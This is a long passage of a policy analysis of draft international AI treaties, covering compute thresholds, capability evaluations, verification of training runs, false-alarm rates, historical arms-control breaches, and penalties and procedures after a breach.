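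Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, developers could do with 10²⁴ operations in a little over four years what takes 10²⁶ now, and after two years a cluster of fewer than two chips would be as risky as one of 16 chips today. A single advance can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

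In December 2026 Anthropic provided more evidence that compute limits become outdated. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), showed that the company's models had become better at predicting text over time. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule that applied only above 10²⁶, the figure in California's law, would not cover most of them. The 10²⁴ limit in two of the drafts is a hundred times lower and would probably still cover them.

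Writing on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough for dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations, and that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov's figures are guesses, but his point about dangerous capabilities is sound. The disclosure implies that a compute treaty would be useful for less time, but it does not show that such a treaty would already fail.

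The drafts provide for lowering the limits. Miotti's would have the parties review their limit once a year, but by then it could be three times too high. Under the superintelligence agreement, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could therefore keep a limit that had become too weak by blocking approval.

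Other measures might stay useful for longer. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms would not loosen such a limit, because it applies to what the model has learned. But according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan objected that pretraining loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning, which comes later. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but a lower score on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan added that developers could worsen their loss on purpose without weakening the model. They might also shift their effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks the risk of unintended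 behaviour may be greater.

A treaty could limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In an example in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), that share falls from 66 to 20 percent. The limit applies regardless of the size of any single run, so a company could not evade it by splitting a project into smaller runs. But someone must decide which work counts as improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen's basic method starts from companies' own logs. They consider it too weak to verify a slowdown, but think further auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

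### Can an institute judge danger instead?

The conditional treaty uses compute only to select which models to examine, and then relies on judgement. This approach is closer to what governments care about, but easier to dispute. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that changing the wording of a test can significantly alter a model's results, and that testers cannot foresee every way AI could do harm. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

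The draft puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the institute must be "convinced" that the model poses no unacceptable risk. This burden decides the outcome when a test score can't settle the matter. For example, a model might correctly answer expert questions about viruses, and the institute might fear that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could reply that answering questions is very different from guiding a beginner through laboratory work, but would still have to convince the institute.

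This favours caution, but it gives an institute wide discretion, which other governments may not trust it to use fairly. An American institute that paused an American model would give Chinese developers an advantage, so Beijing would doubt that it would ever do so, and Washington would have the same doubt about a Chinese institute. Righetti recommends tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon, but these would probably be too slow to run on every new model.

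Larsen, who also worked on the proposal to limit shares of computing power, examined a limit on pretraining loss with Lifland and Westover in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They concluded that developers could game such a limit, but less easily than a promise to write a viable safety case, because the limit involves a concrete number. Compute limits have the same advantage, since a government can argue for years about whether a risk is acceptable but has less room to argue about whether a run passed 10²⁴ operations.

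Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Tests during development, as in the conditional treaty, reduce this problem but still have to catch a dangerous skill soon after it appears.

A compute threshold is better suited to deciding which models to examine than which to allow. If a threshold for examination is too low, the result is some unnecessary testing, so governments can set it low and leave it unchanged as technology advances. A misplaced threshold for a ban does much more harm, because it either prevents useful models from being built or leaves dangerous ones legal. An outright ban makes sense mainly if one believes that no examiner could reliably recognise a safe model, as Scher and colleagues do about superintelligence.

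### Are such treaties premature or harmful?

Some researchers in Scholefield and colleagues' review consider a treaty infeasible for now. They cite rivalry between states, policy differences among the United States, China and the EU, and how long a treaty takes to negotiate and ratify. They would rather strengthen voluntary standards and existing institutions. Scholefield and colleagues reply that the risks are severe and cross borders, but they concede that governments may act only after seeing concrete harm. They would therefore start with measures that each government can take at home: incident reports, security audits of developers, and identity checks on cloud companies' customers.

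Scher and colleagues also admit that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with a joint declaration, then adding secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs, and setting binding limits later. The incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can tell in advance when a model will become dangerous and a late halt would be harder to enforce. By then, more chips would have spread, perhaps to secret state facilities, and governments would have to police the use of dangerous models as well as their training. This is a strong case for tracking chips early but a weaker one for banning large training runs now, because the same uncertainty would have justified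 a ban at any time in the past decade.

They acknowledge that their treaty could do harm. It would give up the benefits of more capable AI, burden industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and end the American lead. It would also give governments new powers to track chips and to monitor where some AI researchers work, which an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that the present course is more dangerous in this respect too, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They would limit the new powers with narrow legal definitions, transparency and international control. But the abuses could begin as soon as the treaty took effect, while the danger that is supposed to outweigh them depends on someone building a superintelligence and keeping control of it.

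Other critics would rather prepare for dangerous AI than prevent it, for instance by securing computer networks against attack. Scher and colleagues support this work but doubt it would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always cost less to carry out than to defend against, and even a good defence may not be ready before the first attack.

Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, known as the alignment problem. If AI systems could soon do most alignment research themselves, a short pause might suffice. Scher and colleagues think it unwise to count on that, since early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to rely on. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a long halt. Someone who put the chance at one in a million might accept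 everything they say about verification and still reject their treaty. That person could more easily support the conditional treaty, which stops a developer only when an institute finds an unacceptable risk. But if Scher and colleagues are right about how little anyone understands these systems, the institutes would have no sound basis for letting the largest training runs continue.

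## How could a broken commitment be detected?

All the draft treaties depend on someone noticing when a party breaks its commitments. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is of little use if the only evidence about a training run comes from the government that was supposed to prevent it.

### From a promise to a checkable claim

Inspectors can check whether a particular model passed a particular test before its release, but not whether a company "develops AI safely". *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, describes how drafters could restate each broad rule as a claim about things that leave evidence, namely the model, its data and the code that trained it. For example, a duty to watch for dangerous skills becomes a duty to run named tests at fixed intervals of training compute, and a duty to stop developing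 a risky model becomes a claim that nobody has trained a stronger model from it.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, gives similar examples, such as the claim that the model a company uses for internal research is the same one that passed the agreed tests. Some tools can check only one kind of claim, so their builders need governments to say which claims matter most.

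Baker and colleagues start from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and asks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. For AI, they turn this into four questions:

- Did the declared computing happen as described?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Does the party have data centres that it did not declare?

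If a treaty body can answer three of these questions well but the fourth badly, its detection system is weak, because a state that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught.

### Declarations and machine records

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a party declares a data centre with 5,000 H100 chips and says it only runs a chatbot. Sixteen such chips would need about two years to reach the limit, so 5,000 would need two or three days. The treaty body would therefore have to check whether the chips are only running the chatbot or are also training a model.

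Each party's declaration of its AI chips should cover who owns them, where they are and what they have run, so that the treaty body has something to check. If the declaration later proves false, the treaty body can establish a breach without proving intent. But a declaration does not show what the party left out, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had also relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

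If a cloud company runs a data centre, its billing records show how many chips each customer used and for how long, but not what the chips computed. These records don't exist for a data centre that a developer or a ministry runs for itself. Software can estimate the type of work from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested them on operators who try to disguise their work.

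Electricity meters can show that a data centre is running at high load for days, as a large training run requires, but a climate simulation can look much the same. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) mentions early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help tell the two apart, and calls for experiments in working data centres.

The verifier can get stronger evidence by repeating some of the work. The operator keeps a detailed log, including snapshots of any model in training, and the verifier reruns randomly chosen pieces to see whether the results match. In the design from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the operator commits to its records before the verifier chooses the sample, which makes it hard to rewrite them afterwards. The verifier can then add up the confirmed work. If the chatbot accounts for nearly all the computing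 time available on the 5,000 chips, too little remains for a banned run.

These sums are approximate, which matters when a violation is close to the limit. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect computing by thousands of chips over several months. At the rate assumed above, even 2,000 chips working for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft limit of 10²⁴. A method that reliably detects a violation of that size could miss one just above the limit.

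### Inspectors and intelligence agencies

Inspectors can count the chips, compare their ID numbers with a register, look for signs of tampering and install cameras that record between visits. In our example, they could confirm that all 5,000 chips were present, but not what the chips computed last week. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

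Finding undeclared sites is harder. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register new chips as they left the factory. The millions of chips already sold are a bigger problem, because no central body has tracked them.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other state's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods and places this kind of monitoring among those that need little or no access from the suspected state. Satellites can spot construction and waste heat, and financial records can reveal large purchases of equipment. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. But a satellite image is unlikely to show whether a data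 centre runs AI, and may not even distinguish it from other industrial buildings.

Intelligence is also hard for a treaty body to use as evidence, because a government may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something and other parties may suspect it of inventing the charge. Still, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. A council could use a tip to decide where to send inspectors, then rely on what they found.

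### Reports from staff

People who work on a project may know things that monitoring equipment does not record, such as an order to falsify a test result. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Electricians, guards and suppliers may also know about a data centre that their government has not declared.

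An anonymous reporting website would not protect an employee whose own government monitors their computer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty require relevant employees to regularly visit, in person, an office secured by the verifier. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not reveal who had reported something. Even employees who had never realised that anything was wrong could compare their employer's declaration with what they knew of their own work.

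The treaty could also offer whistleblowers money or asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Rewards may attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only when other evidence confirms a report. Asylum may not protect relatives who stay behind, so a treaty should make reprisals a breach in themselves.

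Relying on staff to report violations needs no new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work against a determined state. A small, loyal team might never report a violation, and as AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report one.

### What is ready now?

Baker and colleagues' 2025 study reviewed research on AI, computer security and arms control, and drew on interviews with 18 experts. It arranged the most promising methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, could answer all four questions on its own, so a state would have to deceive several independent systems at once. The table compares the study's view of each layer with the closest estimates in two other studies. Scher and Thiergart's time estimates cover both design and introduction.

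| Layer | What it checks | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Severe unsolved problems; chips may need replacing | 1–4 years for secure processing areas on chips | Needs research |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | 2–5 years for secure add-on devices | Needs research |
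| Sensors, with reruns of declared work | Whether power use and results match the declaration | Unsolved technical problems | 1–3 years for sensors; 1–5 for reruns | Rough power checks usable now; reruns need research |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Close to ready | Under a year | Not rated |
| Staff interviews | Whether accounts agree | Simple, with precedents | Under a year | Not rated |
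| National intelligence | Signs of hidden sites or projects | In use for other treaties | Under a year for satellites and human sources | Not rated |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates. They also assume that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. No government has yet shown that urgency about AI.

Ansari rated twenty hardware methods on a four-step scale, from usable now to speculative. Physical inspection and coarse power monitoring are usable now. But many of the methods a multilateral treaty would need most, such as chips that count their own operations, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

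Ansari's timetable is longer than Scher and Thiergart's two to five years for add-on devices, largely because they would fit these to chips already in use, while his depends on new chips replacing old ones. Only a few companies can make advanced chips today, which gives governments a way to require new features, but Ansari thinks this advantage could erode between about 2032 and 2036. If the add-on devices prove insecure, the slower route might finish too late.

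Chinese and Western researchers reached a similarly cautious view in November 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It treats them as complementary and describes them as varying in maturity. Inspections and interviews would presumably count as oversight, rerunning a training segment as proof, and sensors or special chips as infrastructure. The researchers want both countries to take part in research on new methods, so that each can trust the results.

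A treaty signed now could include chip registers, inspections, cameras, interviews and protections for staff who report violations, and states could also use satellites and spies. Together, these could establish where most new chips are and make a large secret project risky, but they could not prove what a foreign data centre had computed. A limit on the number of chips a state owns would be much easier to check than a limit on how it uses them, because the only remaining problem would be finding undeclared chips.

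### What does a first alarm mean?

Any automatic test will sometimes flag sites that are following the rules. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 declared data centres, 10 of which are in breach. Each month, a test of their power records flags 90 percent of the sites in breach and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. These rates are assumptions, because Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use.

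Suppose a monthly test covers 1,000 sites, 10 of which are in breach. If it catches 9 of those 10 and raises false alarms at about 50 of the 990 compliant sites, only about 15 percent of its alarms (9 of 59) are real. If just one site were in breach, about 2 percent of alarms would be real. Over a year, compliant operators would face roughly 600 false alarms.

A second check makes the results much more reliable if it fails for different reasons than the first. If inspectors visited all 59 sites and their check had the same error rates as the power test, they would confirm about 8 of the 9 real breaches and wrongly accuse two or three compliant sites. About three-quarters of the sites flagged twice would then be in breach. The gain would disappear if the inspectors read the same meter again, because the climate simulation that caused the first alarm would also cause the second.

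A first alarm should oblige the suspected party to answer questions but carry no penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in some arms control treaties. If the answer did not settle the matter, the verifier would check the suspicious site more intensively, and then ask for more access than the treaty normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the party switch off the chips during the investigation.

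The early questions should probably be private, since a public accusation that is 85 percent likely to be wrong would soon discredit the system. Answers also need to be due within days, because the 5,000 chips in our example could finish a banned run in less than a week. A party that refused to answer would be in breach however it had used its chips, because otherwise silence would be the best response to every alarm.

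### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a clear rule can achieve little when nobody can check compliance. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

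The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and joined it, but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

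The convention made the programme illegal, which gave other governments grounds to demand its end. But it neither prevented nor exposed the violation, and the parties that complied were less safe than they believed.

The Soviet case is also a reason to expect less from staff reporting. The programme was large, yet it took fourteen years for a senior insider to reveal its scale. Soviet scientists had no protected way to speak and could rarely travel, so a treaty that guaranteed regular private meetings with staff might do better. Relying on those meetings alone would still be unwise.

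Several governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected the draft agreement, arguing that it would endanger military and commercial secrets without catching countries that cheated.

### How much must inspectors see?

The objection about secrets is at least as strong for AI. A trained model is a computer file, and anyone who copied it would gain much of what its developer had spent years and billions of dollars creating. Inspectors from a rival state would therefore have a strong incentive to use their access to spy.

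One way to detect a broken commitment is to let inspectors see results without the underlying data. An article in Lawfare describes "privacy-preserving" techniques in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. A test of a model, for example, could return only "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

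Both sides must trust the computers that run the program. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* outlines a scheme that combines simple verification devices in ordinary data centres with a separate, mutually verified data centre for the confidential work. Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could share control of such a centre, with the verifier supplying and guarding the machines while the inspected state guards the building and controls what information leaves it. Inspectors would read the devices' logs on site, under escort, as IAEA inspectors do.

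Drafters can also limit where inspectors go. Baker and colleagues would exempt small computing sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspecting a data centre does not expose a base. The choice of inspectors could help too. The Lowy Institute proposes a role for countries such as Australia, which has no frontier developer to favour or programme that could use a rival's secrets. It concedes that Beijing would hardly see an American ally as neutral, so Australians would be more credible as part of an international team.

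A bare "fail" does not show the inspected state what went wrong or help it contest the result, but every additional detail could reveal something secret. Some of the best safety tests involve retraining a model or examining its inner workings, which requires far more access than a pass-or-fail check. The technology is also immature. Ansari noted in April 2026 that confidential processing on Nvidia's AI chips did not yet work across many chips at once, which tests of the largest models would require.

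Governments could begin with checks that reveal little sensitive information. The locations of data centres are much less sensitive than the models inside them, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Baker recommended setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments wanted to. Governments could start with chip counts and staff interviews, then add confidential tests of models when both sides trusted the equipment.

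Secrecy may prevent states from detecting broken commitments about weapons. The Oxford Martin School expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile military devices. Trump and Xi's November 2026 promise to keep humans involved in major military decisions would be among the hardest to check, because the evidence would be inside the command systems that each side most wants to hide.

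## What should happen after a breach?

Finding a breach changes a government's behaviour only if the government expects consequences. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem for arms control in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", and scholars of international law still disagree about what should follow. Some think that most breaches are honest failures, which the parties should sort out together, while others think that treaties that demand a lot of their parties fail without penalties.

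### Mistakes or cheating?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the best-known case for patience. Chayes and Chayes assume that governments generally mean to keep their treaties. Negotiators spend years fitting a treaty to their countries' interests, officials follow existing rules because constantly reconsidering them takes time and effort, and most leaders feel some obligation to keep a promise. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this assumption with statistics. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no sensible way to turn that record into a compliance rate. They adopt the assumption because it directs attention to what usually goes wrong.

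Chayes and Chayes find three common causes of apparent breaches: the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. All three could easily happen with AI. Two agencies might count training operations differently, a small ministry might employ nobody who can audit a data centre, and a country might need two years to trace the chips its companies have already sold. Sanctions would not fix any of these problems. Chayes and Chayes also argue that sanctions are rarely used because they are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

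Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but argue that this may be because states choose treaties that require little of them. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The American–Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s were shallow by this standard, since their limits largely matched what both sides already planned to build.

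They illustrate the argument with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side threatens to retaliate for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's value. Even a threat to retaliate forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the result suggests that some worthwhile treaties may be impossible to enforce.

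The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in 1922 limited the size of warships. Japan broke it systematically and often in secret. One Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers also exceeded their limit, at nearly 36,000 tons instead of 33,000. These breaches are hard to explain as a series of misunderstandings. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about.

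The 1987 and 1991 treaties that cut American and Soviet nuclear missiles were deep but had no penalty provisions, which is a problem for Downs and colleagues' argument. They reply that the Soviet Union's collapse makes it impossible to say what it would otherwise have built. That reply works better for the 1991 treaty than for the 1987 one, which the two governments signed four years before the collapse.

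An AI treaty would probably contain both shallow and deep clauses. A government gives up little by reporting an incident, so a late report most likely means confusion or a lack of staff. Two of the draft treaties would require states to give up training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the United States or China could lose a military and commercial lead by complying. On clauses like this, Downs and colleagues have the better argument. Chayes and Chayes think that a treaty needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance, which is sensible for tariffs or fishing quotas. If a single hidden training run could produce a dangerous system, 99 percent compliance might not be acceptable.

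Whether a government disclosed a breach itself helps to show if the breach was accidental or deliberate. A government that declares a training run but miscalculates its size has made a mistake, while one that leaves a data centre off its register has probably done so on purpose. The treaty should therefore attach mild consequences to admitting an error and severe ones to concealing it.

### From questions to sanctions

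Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and two independent checks suggest that a party is using 5,000 H100 chips for a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The run would take about a week.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require a suspected party to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can call for an inspection, and the party must open the site within 24 hours. If the party used all the time allowed, inspectors could enter six days after the concern was raised at the earliest, when the run would be nearly finished. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, which requires consensus,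 and the suspected party must also approve the inspectors.

If the party admits the breach, it and the council can agree on a correction plan that sets out what the party will do and by when. Deleting the model is a weak demand, because a copy fits on a few storage drives. The council can more easily check that the 5,000 chips are under continuous monitoring and that the engineers have attended interviews. A party that really did miscount should find such a plan easy to accept.

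If the party refuses a plan or misses its deadlines, the council can publish what it found. Publication embarrasses the party and gives other governments, investors and customers a reason to act. The council needs to say which rule the party broke and how strong the evidence is, but it can leave out technical details that would help others build the same system.

*Loss of privileges.* The other parties can suspend the violator's vote, its say in choosing inspectors, or its access to benefits such as shared research. These steps do the other parties little harm and are easy to reverse, but they won't deter a government that wants a powerful model badly enough to give up its vote for it.

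*Trade or chip restrictions.* Cutting off AI chips suits the offence because it limits what the violator can do next, and it would hurt most countries quickly. It is a weaker threat against China, because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. A treaty could create leverage by easing those restrictions for parties that comply and restoring them after a breach. But China could retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, as it did during the tariff dispute of 2025.

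A breach could be referred to the UN Security Council, which can order every UN member to apply sanctions. No council under an AI treaty would have that power. But the United States and China could each veto such an order.

The response to a breach need not start with the mildest measure. The council could begin with questions if a training run was declared and go straight to restrictions if it was hidden. Otherwise, a government that planned to cheat could count on several harmless warnings before it faced any restrictions.

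General treaty law also provides a remedy that needs no council. Under the United Nations' convention on treaties, a serious breach of a two-party treaty allows the other party to suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, any other party may suspend its own obligations towards the rest if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as a secret superintelligence project presumably would. But this remedy leaves states free to race for superintelligence. It punishes the violator by bringing back the danger the treaty was meant to prevent, which also threatens the state that suspends its obligations.

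### When does cheating stop paying?

A government that weighs only costs and benefits will obey a rule if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a state gains 10 from a breach and faces a penalty of 30 if caught. If the chance of detection is one in four, the expected penalty is 7.5, which is less than the gain. At 40 percent it is 12, which is more. The chance of detection must therefore exceed one third for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. Downs and colleagues emphasise that the penalty has to be judged against the violator's gain, not the harm to others, so a penalty that seems fair may still be too small.

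This calculation assumes that the cheat keeps the gain after being caught. If the other parties could take it away, a detected cheat would lose the gain of 10 and suffer the penalty of 30, and the chance of detection would need to exceed only one quarter. With AI they often couldn't, because people can copy a model and researchers remember what they learned from training it. A large enough lead might even put a state beyond punishment, which would raise the gain and lower the penalty. If the gain were 40 and the penalty 30, a state would come out ahead by cheating even if detection were certain. The parties would then have to stop the training run before it produced the gain.

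The penalty must also be believable. Suppose a government is certain its breach would be detected but sees only a one-in-two chance of being punished for it. The expected penalty falls to 15. It falls further if detection is less certain, and the chance of detection must exceed two thirds to deter a breach. If the chance of punishment is one in three or lower, even certain detection is not enough, so better sensors and more inspectors would not solve the problem. The chance might well be that low for the United States or China, because sanctions on either would badly damage the economies of the states imposing them, and both countries have UN Security Council vetoes and nuclear weapons.

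The formula leaves out some reasons for restraint. Chayes and Chayes argue that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system in breach of the 1972 treaty limiting such systems, the United States would have reacted far more strongly than if the same system had been legal. It would have become more hostile in all its dealings with the Soviet Union, and cooperation would have suffered for years. A government might fear such a reaction even if the treaty named no penalty. It might also expect to gain less from a breach if it took seriously the possibility of losing control of the AI it built.

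In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, the law scholar Shlomit Wagman (2026), who chaired the risk group of an international body against money laundering, doubts that verification between the two governments can ever be perfect. She would instead make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice. The governments would agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on development steps that must pause when the signs appear. Pausing early would help because the parties would act while they still had little to gain from cheating. But they would also have to agree on what counts as a rapid rise when one of them would have to stop as a result.

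### How long can a procedure take?

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks progress by models' time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's test tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2 to the power of *m*/3.6 in *m* months.

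| Procedure | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification under the superintelligence draft | 5 days | 3 percent |
| A fast inquiry | 90 days | 1.8 times |
| A short notice of withdrawal | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| A typical treaty review, or a long notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 10 times |
| A World Trade Organization panel at its time limit | 18 months | 32 times |

A council that took a year to rule would therefore be judging an outdated model. If the violator kept working in the meantime, its newest systems might handle tasks ten times as long as those the disputed model could handle, while the parties that obeyed the treaty would have made little or no progress.

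The tenfold figure is rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put yearly growth between 8 and 13 times. A tenfold rise also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend also describes companies that compete openly with enormous resources. A secret project would probably move more slowly, especially if the treaty had slowed the published research it could borrow from. Even at half the speed, a year would bring more than a threefold rise.

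One answer is provisional suspension, in which the suspected party stops the disputed activity while inspectors establish the facts. Courts do something similar when they order a builder to stop work until they have decided who owns the land. A training run is fairly easy to suspend, because developers save copies of the model during training and can resume from the latest one. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 5,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $3.4 million. That is small compared with the cost of a frontier model, and the parties could reimburse it from a common fund if the suspicion proved false.

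A state could use suspension to slow a competitor down, and false alarms would be common. In the previous section's example of 1,000 data centres, suspending every site after a first alarm would stop about 50 innocent sites a month to catch 9 guilty ones. Suspending sites only after a second, independent check confirmed the alarm would stop two or three innocent sites and catch 8 guilty ones. So it seems best to require the second check, suspend only the disputed run, and let the order lapse after two weeks unless the council renews it. Because only the disputed run would stop, a chatbot that hospitals use could keep running on the other chips.

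If a council of the United States and China needs consensus to authorize a response to a breach, the accused country can block it. World trade law offers a way around this. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, and complaining countries got permission to retaliate only once. The World Trade Organization reversed the rule, so that a ruling takes effect unless every member opposes it. Downs and colleagues think that governments would not have agreed to the deeper trade commitments of that time without this change.

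On a council of two, such a rule would let each country suspend the other's training whenever it liked, so the treaty would have to cap the number of suspensions or give the decision to independent experts. Even automatic rules do not fully bind a great power. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which by December 2019 could no longer hear cases. A country that lost a case could then avoid a final ruling by appealing.

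### Ozone, dirty money and plutonium

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a procedure close to the one Chayes and Chayes recommend. A committee of ten parties examines suspected breaches, and a party can report itself. In 1995 Russia warned that it could not stop making the chemicals by the 1996 deadline. The other parties restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and arranged financial help on condition that Russia supplied data. Russia ended production in 2000, almost five years late.

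This was a success, but perhaps an easy one. Downs and colleagues call the protocol shallow, and cite research suggesting that polluters were already willing to make most of the cuts. Russia was short of money and had no strategic reason to keep making refrigerants. A grant to close its factories would not persuade a country that had breached an AI treaty to gain a military lead. Illegal production of banned chemicals can also be detected in air samples, while a training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell.

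The Financial Action Task Force, on whose risk group Wagman served, has no treaty. Its member governments set standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and experts from other countries review how well each country applies them. A country with poor results usually has a year to improve. If it doesn't, the task force puts it on a public "grey list" with an action plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", which has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

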